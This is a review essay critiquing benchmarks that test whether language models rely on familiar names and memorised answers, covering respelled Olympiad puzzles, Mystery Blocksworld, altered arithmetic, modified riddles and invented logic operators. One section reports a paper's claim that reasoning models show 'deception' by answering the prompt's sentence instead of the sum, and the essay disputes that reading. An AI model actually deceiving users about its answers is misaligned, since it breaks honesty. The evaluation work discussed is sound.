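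Five problems from the 2025 competition, tested before their publication online, provide a check for contamination. When the symbols were renamed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking fell from 25% to 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 25% to 15%, GPT-4o from 16% to 9%, and o3-mini from 10% to 8%. The models can't have memorised the answers to these problems, so memorised answers don't fully explain the gap, though the models could still have known the languages. Five problems are too few to tell whether the gap is smaller on unpublished puzzles than on published ones, so how much contamination contributes remains unknown.

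The best evidence that models used prior knowledge of the languages is that the gap was larger for widely spoken ones. It reached 59 points on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and 57 on an Italian one. In a regression on the logarithm of the number of speakers, the link was significant at the two hardest levels, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. If respelling lowered scores only by making text look odd, the gap should be about as large for Italian as for Kabyle. But tokenisation could produce the same pattern, because tokenisers learn from common text and respelling a widely used language breaks up more familiar fragments, which makes the weakness of the tokenisation check more serious.

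### New puzzles instead of new spellings

The newest models in Khouja and colleagues' comparison date from 2025, and none scored above 0.5 on the respelled puzzles. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested later models on the unseen problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The five problems concerned languages with very little written text, such as Komnzo and Yélî Dnye. Members of the official jury marked the answers of selected systems with the rubrics they used for contestants, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. Some frontier models may have known a little of some of the languages, but this knowledge didn't significantly help them.

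The best models can therefore now infer the rules of an unfamiliar language. The earlier scores may also have been too low, because automatic scoring ranked systems in the same order as the jury but underrated the strong ones. Khouja and colleagues accepted only exact answers because partial credit rewards copying. When Claude Opus 4.1 had to translate "your iguana" (plural "your") into Ulwa, it wrote *kahmana* instead of *kahmanama*. The two words look alike, but the model had used the wrong possessive.

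Nobody respelled the 2026 Olympiad problems, so the novelty gap wasn't measured on them. The results show that Claude Opus 4.8 can solve new puzzles, but not how its accuracy would change if they were respelled.

### Mystery Blocksworld

The best-known precedent for this method is Mystery Blocksworld, a planning task in *PlanBench* (2022). In the original Blocksworld, a robot hand picks up, puts down, stacks and unstacks blocks until they match a goal. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", and unstacking one becomes "feast". Before attacking an object, the model has to check the facts "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony", which mean that the block has nothing on top, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty.

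For two years, models solved at most a few percent of the Mystery puzzles, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 52.8% of them, compared with 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles. With random names it solved 37.3%, and earlier models solved none. If the familiar meanings of "attack" and "feast" had been the main obstacle, the puzzles with random names should have been easier than the Mystery ones.

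The newest results are much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and replaced all names with random strings. The current version of the paper includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in 2026. The last row of the table shows a conventional planning program, which ignores what names mean. Its scores are the same with the original names and the random strings, which illustrates that renaming leaves the formal problem unchanged.

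| System | All tasks (of 360): ordinary names | Random names | Novelty gap in points | Blocksworld (of 45): ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 3 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 | 29 | 29 |

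A novelty gap means little without the underlying scores. GPT-4.1 lost every task it had solved, but its gap is smaller than GPT-5's because it had solved only 20.

In its chain of thought, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Blocksworld and three other renamed domains from their structure, so it could have used familiar strategies on them. It never identified the other four. Recognition doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the model solved seven fewer tasks after renaming in both groups. From the published counts, it solved 104 ordinary tasks and 97 renamed ones in the domains it recognised, and 141 ordinary tasks and 134 renamed ones in the rest.

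The model did need many more reasoning tokens for the renamed tasks, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar increase in a smaller model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose successful solutions to Mystery Blocksworld typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for ordinary Blocksworld. Familiar names seem to reduce the amount of reasoning a model needs, though it can often solve the tasks without them. If a test sets a tight token limit, the need for extra tokens will lower accuracy.

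Models without this training depend more on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld puzzles with a growing share of the vocabulary renamed. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all. With so few puzzles, the 95% confidence intervals for the original and fully renamed versions overlap slightly (52–80% and 26–55%), but the comparison is stronger than the overlap suggests because every version used the same puzzles.

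Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the loss of meaning, because the puzzles were otherwise identical. But the additional failures were a mix of forbidden and malformed actions, and a model can produce a malformed action by miscopying a meaningless string in a plan that might otherwise have worked.

### Proofs without the names of arithmetic

Familiar names could matter even more in proofs, since a model has seen "add" in many proofs about addition. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this with the Natural Number Game, a series of exercises in the proof-checking language Lean. The player starts from a few axioms about whole numbers and proves a sequence of arithmetic facts, using only the definitions and the facts already proved. Lean checks every proof, so no one has to judge whether an answer is correct.

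Li scrambled the names in 68 of these problems to different degrees. A noise level λ between 0 and 1 sets the probability that a character changes:

*P* = λ^2.5

About 2% of characters change at λ = 0.2, about 28% at λ = 0.6, and all of them at λ = 1. The procedure also inserts and deletes some characters. Five models attempted every problem five times at each of six noise levels.

The accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed significantly with the noise level (p = 0.02 and 0.0001), and Li reports that it fell. The change wasn't significant for the three reasoning models, GPT-5 (p = 0.09), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31), which is specialised in proofs. Li concludes that these models "maintain the same accuracy", but a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that. The tests may have missed a small loss, and GPT-5's p-value is close to the usual threshold of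 0.05.

All five models took significantly longer to respond when the names were scrambled. Li attributes the delay to rebuilding the logical context without familiar cues, and the extra reasoning tokens in the planning experiments make this plausible. But Li measured the time between sending a query and receiving the reply, and random strings of unusual characters take more tokens to write than "add" does, so some of the delay could come from writing out the names. Counting the reasoning tokens separately from the tokens used for names would settle this.

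Li acknowledges that a model might recognise ordinary arithmetic under the new names, as Gemini did with Blocksworld. No model's output in the experiment mentioned this, but that is weak evidence against it, since a model could recognise the arithmetic without writing that down.

### When renaming adds work

A novelty gap is informative only if the two versions take the same steps to solve. In a respelled Olympiad puzzle, the solver never has to translate anything back into Turkish. Other tests require extra steps, which makes their results harder to interpret.

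Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, replaced symbols in arithmetic and other rule-based tasks. They write Γ (gamma) for accuracy with the original symbols and Γ_M for accuracy after the replacement. Their "memory dependence score" is

Δ = Γ − Γ_M

which is the novelty gap under another name. For Llama 3.3 70B, Δ was 0.11 when they replaced only the operators, such as plus signs, and 0.42 when they replaced only the numbers. They found the same pattern in nearly all models and concluded that models memorise particular numbers instead of learning abstract rules.

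Their method suggests that the extra steps may be a simpler explanation. If 0 and 1 become A and B but the stated rule still refers to 0 and 1, the model has to translate each letter into a digit, calculate, and translate the result back. A sum has many digits and usually one operator, so replacing the digits adds more work than replacing the operator. A control could keep the ordinary digits and add an equally long but familiar conversion.

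Δ also depends on how much accuracy a model has to lose, as with GPT-4.1. When Ma and colleagues prompted a preview version of QwQ-32B to write out its reasoning, its average Γ rose from 0.22 to 0.50, and its Δ for operators rose from 0.02 to 0.31. They suggest that a chain of thought may strengthen a model's reliance on particular tokens. But Δ may have been low without written reasoning only because the model got so little right.

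Their proposal for combining the two scores has a related flaw. It is a weighted average of Γ and 1 − Δ. With equal weights, this works out as

½Γ + ½(1 − Γ + Γ_M) = ½ + ½Γ_M

The original accuracy cancels out, and a model that gets everything wrong scores 0.5. Reporting Γ and Γ_M separately would be clearer.

Their training experiment is more informative. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with replaced symbols, and its accuracy on one such task rose from 13% to 60%. The model didn't improve similarly on a task with a different replacement scheme, so it seems to have learned the first task's scheme. Computer science undergraduates scored 97% on the first task but only 47% on the second, so the second was evidently hard for other reasons too.

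Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, go further and rewrite whole statements. Their benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions about formal logic, family relationships, number series and directions. Without worked examples, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 98% on the original logic questions to 56% on the rewritten ones. Averaged over the four kinds of question, GPT-5 lost 27% of its original accuracy, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its thinking mode lost 47.5%. The researchers conclude that models rely on surface patterns.

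Many of the rewritten questions take longer to solve. A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes a six-stage walk with detours that cancel out. "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the great-grandfather's only grandson's son's sister-in-law's husband of B". Even a solver that knows the rules perfectly has more chances to make a mistake on the longer version, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that it relied on familiar wording.

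Some of the rewrites aren't equivalent to the originals. A sister-in-law's husband may be one's brother, but not if she is one's wife's sister. The paper's rewrite of "Humans are mammals" denies that if something other than an animal exists, then some human is not a mammal. An "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the rewrite also asserts that something other than an animal exists, which the original doesn't. Borah and colleagues report that two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both versions, so people could evidently tell what the questions were meant to say, but the versions still differ in length.

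One change to the number series works against the test's aim of ruling out memorisation. In its most extreme form, it replaces each number with its MD5 hash, a 32-character string that a standard formula computes from the number. Nobody can read the number off the string, and calculating hashes by hand is impractical, so a model without tools could realistically recover the number only by remembering its hash from training text. In one example, GPT-5 decoded the hashes, found the pattern and identified the missing number as 31, but then gave the next number in the series, 141, as its answer.

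## Tests in which the familiar meaning predicts a wrong answer

A test with misleading symbols can look for more than a drop in accuracy, because leakage should produce one particular error, the default answer.

Suppose a prompt states that "five" means 3 and "two" means 6, then asks for "five" plus "two". The right answer is 9, and the default answer, based on the words' usual meanings, is 7. A model that looks up both words correctly but adds badly might answer 8 or 10. If two models each get 80 of 100 such sums right, their accuracy is the same, but their errors can differ. If one model's 20 errors are all default answers and the other's are scattered, only the first shows clear signs of leakage.

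The default answer has to differ from the right one for this test to work. If "two" meant 4 instead, both answers would be 7. The default answer also has to be an error that a model is unlikely to make for another reason. Even then, the test is better at detecting leakage than at ruling it out, because an association could disrupt a calculation without supplying an answer.

### A sum that reads as a question

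In De Leeuw and colleagues' example about the capital of France, each word stands for one character of the sum, and so does the comma:

| what | is | the | capital | of | France | , | answer | in | one | word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | + | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | = |

The dictionary also makes "studio" stand for 9, so the answer, 40,896, becomes "is answer the studio ,". The paper mistakenly leaves out the final comma, which stands for 6, so its printed answer translates to 4,089.

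The researchers varied how much meaning the symbols carried, which they call semantic load. They wrote the sum 854 + 936, for example, in five ways:

- random letters, beginning "ahxa rcxxy rnc"
- unrelated words, beginning "work sum feast"
- a statement, "the cat jumped over a garden fence ."
- a request for a longer text, "write code for a basic HTML webpage template"
- a question with a short answer, "how do you say strawberry in Spanish ?"

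They did the same for four other sums and ran every prompt ten times, which gave 50 answers per model at each level. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Of the four models, only OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 are reasoning models.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
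| Statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Question with a short answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

With random letters, all four models got at least 94% of the sums right, so they could carry out about a dozen substitutions and an addition. Something about the meaningful sentences lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 54 percentage points.

GPT-4o never gave a default answer at any level, and all its errors were wrong sums. Of the 1,000 answers from the four models, only ten responded to the sentence instead of the sum, seven from r1 and three from o1. Those three were o1's only errors in the experiment, so the most accurate model shows the clearest sign of leakage, though in only about 1% of its answers.

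De Leeuw and colleagues call the wrong sums a "hidden effect" of meaning on the calculation. They may be right, but a copying slip or an arithmetic mistake could also produce a wrong sum. Some of their prompts could distinguish these explanations. In "generate the next number in this sequence three six nine", which stands for 8517 + 6904, the word "three" means 0, "six" means 4 and "nine" is the equals sign. The right answer is 15,421. A model that read "three" as 3 and "six" as 6 but decoded everything else correctly would get 15,453, so that answer would be good evidence of leakage. The published table records only that the sum was wrong, not what the model answered.

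The researchers also count confused responses as deception, such as when a model does the sum but gives something else as its final answer. Confused responses made up 16% of r1's responses at the last level. But r1 also made no proper attempt at 4% of the sums in random letters, which have no meaning that could mislead it.

### Do the wrong sums show that models can't reason?

o1's scores are hard to square with De Leeuw and colleagues' conclusion that such models have no genuine reasoning capacities. The model gave the right sum in 247 of 250 runs, including 47 of the 50 in which the symbols formed a question. If GPT-4o's wrong answers count against reasoning, these should count in favour of it, at least in the sense of applying the rules in the prompt.

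Some of the hardest prompts contain competing instructions. Two of the five questions end with "answer in one word", and one of the longer requests asks for a translation of "the previous text" and ends with "do nothing else". The dictionary comes first, so there is previous text to translate. A model that follows such an instruction may simply have prioritized the wrong part of the prompt. "Answer in one word" could also explain some of GPT-4o's wrong sums, if it made the model less likely to write out its steps. DeepSeek v3, which tends to write out its steps without being asked, still got 88% right at that level.

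Each level has only five sentences, so a single sentence that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by 20 points, which is the whole difference between GPT-4o's last two scores. The test also has no condition that keeps a question's words while scrambling their order. One could reassign the same words so that the sum read "word the in capital France" and so on. If accuracy recovered, that would indicate that the question caused the errors, whereas if it stayed low, the cause would be the individual symbols, such as commas and short words that are easy to skip. The level with unrelated words can't distinguish these causes because it uses different words and no punctuation.

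The table also shows identical scores for GPT-4o and r1 from the second level on (90%, 82%, 60% and 40%). Even if the two models had the same chance of success at each level, independent runs would match at all four only about once in 10,000 times. A match is less surprising if each model always solves some sentences and always fails others, but a copying error is a real possibility. The statistical appendix also lists the same results for both models, so an error would have to be in the underlying data. Anyone relying on r1's figures should first compare the two models' individual answers, starting with the repository the paper links to.

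The paper suggests that a chain of thought may make models more prone to deception. Its evidence is that r1 did worse than v3 and that only the two reasoning models ever answered the sentence. If r1's scores are wrong, its comparison with v3 no longer supports this claim. Whether or not r1's scores are right, o1 did far better than GPT-4o, which is evidence against the claim.

The p-values are too small to rely on. For GPT-4o's fall from 82% to 60%, the paper gives about 0.0005. A paired test produces that figure if every failure at the easier level is matched with a failure at the harder one, but separate runs have no natural pairing. Treating the two sets of 50 runs as independent gives about 0.015, though this still counts ten runs of the same sentence as ten separate pieces of evidence.

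### Changing the rules of arithmetic

In these prompts, the default answer comes from outside arithmetic. One can also change arithmetic itself, so that the ordinary result becomes the default answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, on 11 tasks in which they had changed a condition that people normally take for granted. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so 35 + 47 is 83 instead of 82. Other tasks used ThonPy, an invented programming language that is the same as Python except that it numbers list positions from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

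On most tasks the models did better than chance under the new conditions, but they did consistently worse than under the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability to solve such tasks but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

A model could fail such a test just by overlooking the words "base 9". To check for this, the researchers added an easier question whose answer also depends on the new condition. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (after 8 comes 10). For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. A model that passes this comprehension check but fails the main task has understood the condition to some extent but has trouble applying it.

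However, passing the check doesn't show that the two versions are equally hard. Adding in base 9 takes the same steps as adding in base 10, but "5 + 7 = 12" appears far more often in a model's training data than "5 + 7 = 13". Even a solver that never reverted to base 10 would have less practice in base 9, as a person would. Lower accuracy therefore can't distinguish a model that slips back into base 10 from one that makes mistakes in base 9, but counting how often it gives the base-10 answer, 82, could.

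O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, count the wrong answers that the familiar meaning predicts. They took calculations from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, because models have probably memorised many of the usual results. They then changed the rules in nine ways, such as making the plus sign mean multiplication, exchanging two digits, reversing the digits of every number, or adding a constant to every result. They call it a reversion error when a model gives the ordinary answer where it is wrong, and a novel error when it gives some other wrong number. Redefined logical operators allow the same distinction, since a model may apply the familiar operator instead of the new one.

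The ordinary answer is sometimes right by coincidence. When the digits 1 and 2 change places, 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping the digits back gives 133, the same as the ordinary answer. The paper uses this sum to illustrate the rule, and its sample prompt for swapping 1 and 7, 11 + 77, has the same flaw because the answer is 88 either way. The ordinary answer is right for about 20% of the benchmark's questions, so a model that ignored the new rules would score about 20%. GPT-5 scored 19.8% when the prompt gave neither a rule nor examples.

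| Information in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule nor examples | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 512 examples | 87.2% | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Rule | 83.7% | 71.4% | 81.7% |
| Rule and 512 examples | 96.4% | 76.9% | 81.8% |

When given the rule in a single sentence, all three models overrode some of the most heavily practised facts in their training text most of the time. They did worse when they had to infer the rule from examples, though GPT-5 still did well. As O'Brien and colleagues gave the Qwen model more examples, its reversion errors became rarer and its novel errors more common on most tasks, which suggests that the model went from ignoring the new rule to applying it incorrectly. Reversions remained frequent when the rule was to exchange or reverse digits.

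Some apparent reversions may be correct applications of an unclear rule. One type of question includes the rule that "the numeral system was changed to base 8". The benchmark treats the numbers in the question as ordinary decimals and converts only the result, so 123 + 10 gives 205. But one could just as well do the whole sum in base 8 and get 133, which the benchmark would count as a reversion to ordinary arithmetic. This was one of the tasks the Qwen model struggled with. The ambiguity may also explain why GPT-5 gained almost 13 points when given examples as well as the rule, since the examples show which reading is intended. A comprehension check like Wu and colleagues' would have revealed the problem.

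A model can also make the opposite error to leakage, changing the ordinary answer when it is correct. Rotating the digits of 52 by two places leaves 52, so the ordinary answer is often right under this rule. The Qwen model did worse on these questions when the prompt stated the rule. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that reading about a new rule biases a model toward changing the answer, even when the rule leaves it the same.

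They also compared a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version specialised in mathematics. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general model scored 34.7% and the specialised one 20.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that training on mathematics damages general reasoning. A score so close to 20% suggests, more specifically, that the specialised model mostly kept doing ordinary arithmetic. It is unclear whether it had stronger habits or had become worse at learning from examples. The study has no human baseline, so it does not show how often people would revert to ordinary arithmetic.

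### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

Some tests change a detail in a famous puzzle so that the usual solution no longer works. The familiar answer is associated with the whole text of the puzzle rather than with a single symbol. A model that still gives the usual solution has probably recognised the puzzle, so these tests involve recall of particular texts as well as looser associations.

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and, for each one, wrote a look-alike that can be solved without a trick. In one riddle, three doors lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's door is the safest because the lion must have starved. In the look-alike, the first room is empty and the lion has gone only three days without food, so the first door is the obvious choice.

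Nine models answered every riddle and look-alike ten times. They got 84.9% of the riddles right but 50.7% of the look-alikes. A hundred adults, who each answered three of each kind, got 50.5% of the riddles and 80.5% of the look-alikes right. The models treated the question as a trick question in 90.8% of their wrong answers to look-alikes.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models respond to how a problem looks while people respond to what it requires. But the models had memorised many solutions that might mislead them, whereas hardly any of the participants can have memorised even one. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, which happened in only eight of 600 cases. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles by heart.

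To measure the models' memory, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the look-alike. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the riddle and by 0.76 for the look-alike. This is stronger evidence of leakage than the drop in accuracy, because if the look-alikes were simply confusing, remembering the originals well should not make them harder.

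But a model that remembers a riddle doesn't have to repeat the old answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered the same number of riddles, yet Claude solved 34.6% of the look-alikes and Gemini 86.0%. The prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left no room for a written chain of thought. According to the paper, no model used an extended reasoning mode, but the researchers explicitly disabled it only for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and left the other models on default settings. If Gemini reasons before answering by default, that could account for part of its lead.

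A question that ends with "How is this possible?" suggests that there is something to explain, so looking for a trick isn't unreasonable. A trick does work for some look-alikes. For example, a cowboy who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday could have a horse called Sunday. The researchers accepted logically valid answers of this kind, but the gap between riddles and look-alikes remained whether or not they counted them.

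*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. o3 solved 59.7% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed, so reasoning seems to help a great deal. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues) uses the same approach with elementary school problems.

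Some of the intended answers in *PHANTOM RECALL* are open to dispute. In the original version of one puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that some of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is zero, since ants that all walk clockwise never meet. Three models answered 3/4, but one of them explained that it took the odd phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction", which is a sensible reading of a sentence that seems to contain a mistake. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river and its fur stays dry. The expected explanation is that the dog was bald. The paper describes a frozen river as another plausible explanation but counts it as wrong.

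The paper also states that models do significantly worse than people on the variants. The figures it labels as human accuracy don't support this, because they show how people graded the models' answers, not how people did on the puzzles themselves. Of these two studies, only *The Riddle Riddle* actually compares models with people.

Neither study shows whether the models could have solved the same easy problem in unfamiliar words. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) added a control for this. One of its puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the question is whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some ingenuity. In the simplified version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each can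 meet a yellow one, and then all are maroon. The control version replaces the chameleons with football supporters who change teams when they meet.

For 64 puzzles, the researchers tested the original, the simplified version and the simplified version in a new setting:

| Model | Original | Simplified | Simplified, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
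| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models tested did better in the new setting. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, so most of its loss probably came from the resemblance to the famous puzzle. o1 regained only 9 of 27, so familiar wording can't explain many of its errors on these supposedly trivial problems. Some may come from unclear questions, and some from o1 itself. o3 had lost nothing on the simplified puzzles, but it still gained five points when the setting changed.

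Malek and colleagues also read the models' solutions to a larger set of 97 simplified puzzles. GPT-4o got 31 wrong by reproducing the original solution almost exactly, and o1 got 22 wrong in the same way. The solutions also contained traces of the original that did not make the answer wrong. For example, o1 answered the simplified chameleon puzzle correctly, but it used the methods of the difficult proof without using the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up. Counting default answers would not detect this kind of influence.

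### Similar errors in people

Familiar content misleads people too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, compared people and models on new logic problems whose content agreed with common beliefs, contradicted them or consisted of nonsense words. For example, it doesn't follow from "All students read" and "Some people who read also write essays" that some students write essays, but people often accept the argument because the conclusion is true. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form with the conclusion that some students are professors. Participants in an earlier study that the paper cites accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

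The models, which included GPT-3.5 and several from Google, tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed from the premises. The human participants tended to make the same kind of error. The arguments that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among arguments of the same type.

A question with only two possible answers needs a control version with nonsense words. If an invalid argument has a believable conclusion, that conclusion makes "valid" the expected answer. "Valid" is also the only possible wrong answer, so every error looks like an effect of belief. Both people and models leaned slightly towards "valid" even with nonsense words, so only errors beyond that baseline are evidence that the content mattered.

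Content also affected performance on a harder problem, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D and the 3. When the rule is instead that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, the models also generally did better with realistic rules. Education makes the task easier, but in one earlier study, even mathematics students and professional mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract versions.

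People and models may make these errors for different reasons. A person may accept a believable conclusion to save effort, and the participants who took longer over the Wason task did better. A model may accept the conclusion because it appears in the training text far more often than its denial.

The size of the effect also depended on the task's difficulty. On simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, neither people nor models were significantly less accurate when the right answer contradicted common knowledge. If newer models behave the same way, a test that uses only short sums could miss leakage that appears when the rules are harder to apply.

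## Unfamiliar rules under invented names

Renaming a planning puzzle changes its symbols but not its rules, while base-9 arithmetic changes the rules but keeps the familiar digits and plus sign. An invented operator can be new in its name, its rule or both, so a test has to vary the two separately to find out which one causes errors. There are four combinations, shown here with the logical operation XOR:

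| | Familiar rule | Unfamiliar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar name | XOR with its usual meaning | XOR with a new meaning |
| New name | ZENT, defined as XOR | DREM, defined by a rarer rule |

If accuracy is lower for ZENT than for XOR, the change of name caused the drop, since nothing else differs. A drop from ZENT to DREM comes from the change of rule, though perhaps because DREM's rule is harder to apply rather than because it is less familiar.

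### The Novel Operator Test

ZENT and DREM come from the Novel Operator Test in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*. Each prompt defines an operator with a truth table, which lists the output for every pair of inputs. The test uses four standard operators (AND, OR, XOR and IF-THEN), ZENT, and four operators with new names and less common rules. Here are the new ones, with AND for comparison:

| Inputs | AND | ZENT (= XOR) | BLIF | TARN | QUEX | DREM |
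|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | True | False | False | False | True | True |
| True, False | False | True | True | False | True | False |
| False, True | False | True | False | False | False | False |
| False, False | False | False | False | True | True | True |

Only 16 such tables are possible, and logicians have names for all of them. TARN is usually called NOR, DREM is XNOR, QUEX is IF-THEN with the inputs swapped, and BLIF means "the first but not the second". The rules are therefore rare but not new, so a model might recognise them.

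Each problem applies the operator repeatedly, from left to right, and the depth is the number of applications. Suppose A is true, B and C are false, and the problem is (A DREM B) DREM C, which has depth 2. The first step combines true and false, for which the table gives false. The second step combines that result with C, so both inputs are false and the answer is true. With AND in place of DREM, the answer would be false.

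The researchers gave five models 50 problems per operator at each depth from 1 to 10, except that QwQ-32B did only two of the depths above 5. OpenAI's o3-mini got at least 98% right in every group at every depth. The percentages for three other models were:

| Model | Operators | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | Depth 7 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Standard | 81.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.0 |
| GPT-4o | Rarer rules | 69.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 |
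| GPT-4o | ZENT | 82.0 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard | 95.0 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Rarer rules | 93.0 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ZENT | 100 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Standard | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Rarer rules | 91.5 | 87.5 | 84.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ZENT | 88.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

A chain of ANDs is true only if every input is true, so at depth 5 the answer is False for 63 of the 64 possible sets of inputs. OR, BLIF and QUEX chains are equally lopsided, so a high score on any of these chains is weak evidence that a model applied the rule step by step. TARN and DREM chains are much more balanced, and GPT-4o scored 98% on TARN and 100% on DREM at depth 5, so its good result doesn't depend on the easy chains. It scored lower, between 82% and 100%, on chains that mixed several operators,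 with most of its errors at depth 7.

### Equal accuracy, more work

GPT-4o had no novelty gap at depth 5, but it wrote an average of 343 tokens for the rarer rules and 141 for the standard ones. The researchers infer that it retrieves answers for familiar operators and has to reason about the others. However, most of the difference comes from AND and OR, which have an obvious shortcut and which GPT-4o answered in a single token. IF-THEN is also familiar, but the published averages imply that GPT-4o used about 375 tokens on it, more than on the rarer rules.

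XOR and ZENT make a fairer comparison. GPT-4o averaged 187 tokens for XOR and 357 for ZENT, so the new name alone nearly doubled the length of its answers. This shows that a familiar name changes how a model approaches a task, but it isn't leakage, since almost all the answers were correct.

At depth 2, the extra writing improved accuracy. Models were instructed to answer only "True" or "False", and GPT-4o did so on all 50 XOR problems, getting 62% right. For ZENT it averaged 52 tokens and got 82% right. It did worst on TARN, where its 36% was below the 50% expected from random guessing. When GPT-4o was asked to show its steps on a smaller set of problems, its TARN score rose from 33% to 100%. It could apply the rule, but it often skipped the steps when the problem looked short.

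Skipping steps also explains much of Llama's decline. Llama got 66.5% of the problems with rarer rules right at depth 8, compared with 96% for ZENT, and the researchers conclude that it has trouble with new logic but not with new names. Its worst result was 40% on QUEX at depth 9. The wrong answers there averaged 2 tokens, while the right ones averaged 340, so Llama mostly failed when it didn't write out the steps. It may have done better on ZENT partly because it wrote out the steps for more of those problems. At depth 5, it averaged 241 tokens for ZENT but 124 for the rarer rules.

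Nearly all of Llama's 30 QUEX errors must have been "False" answers, because a chain of nine QUEXes is true for 1,023 of the 1,024 possible sets of inputs. Always answering "True" would have been almost perfect. Llama could have been treating QUEX as AND, since long chains of ANDs are nearly always false, but a habit of guessing "False" would produce the same pattern of errors.

### Does the name matter?

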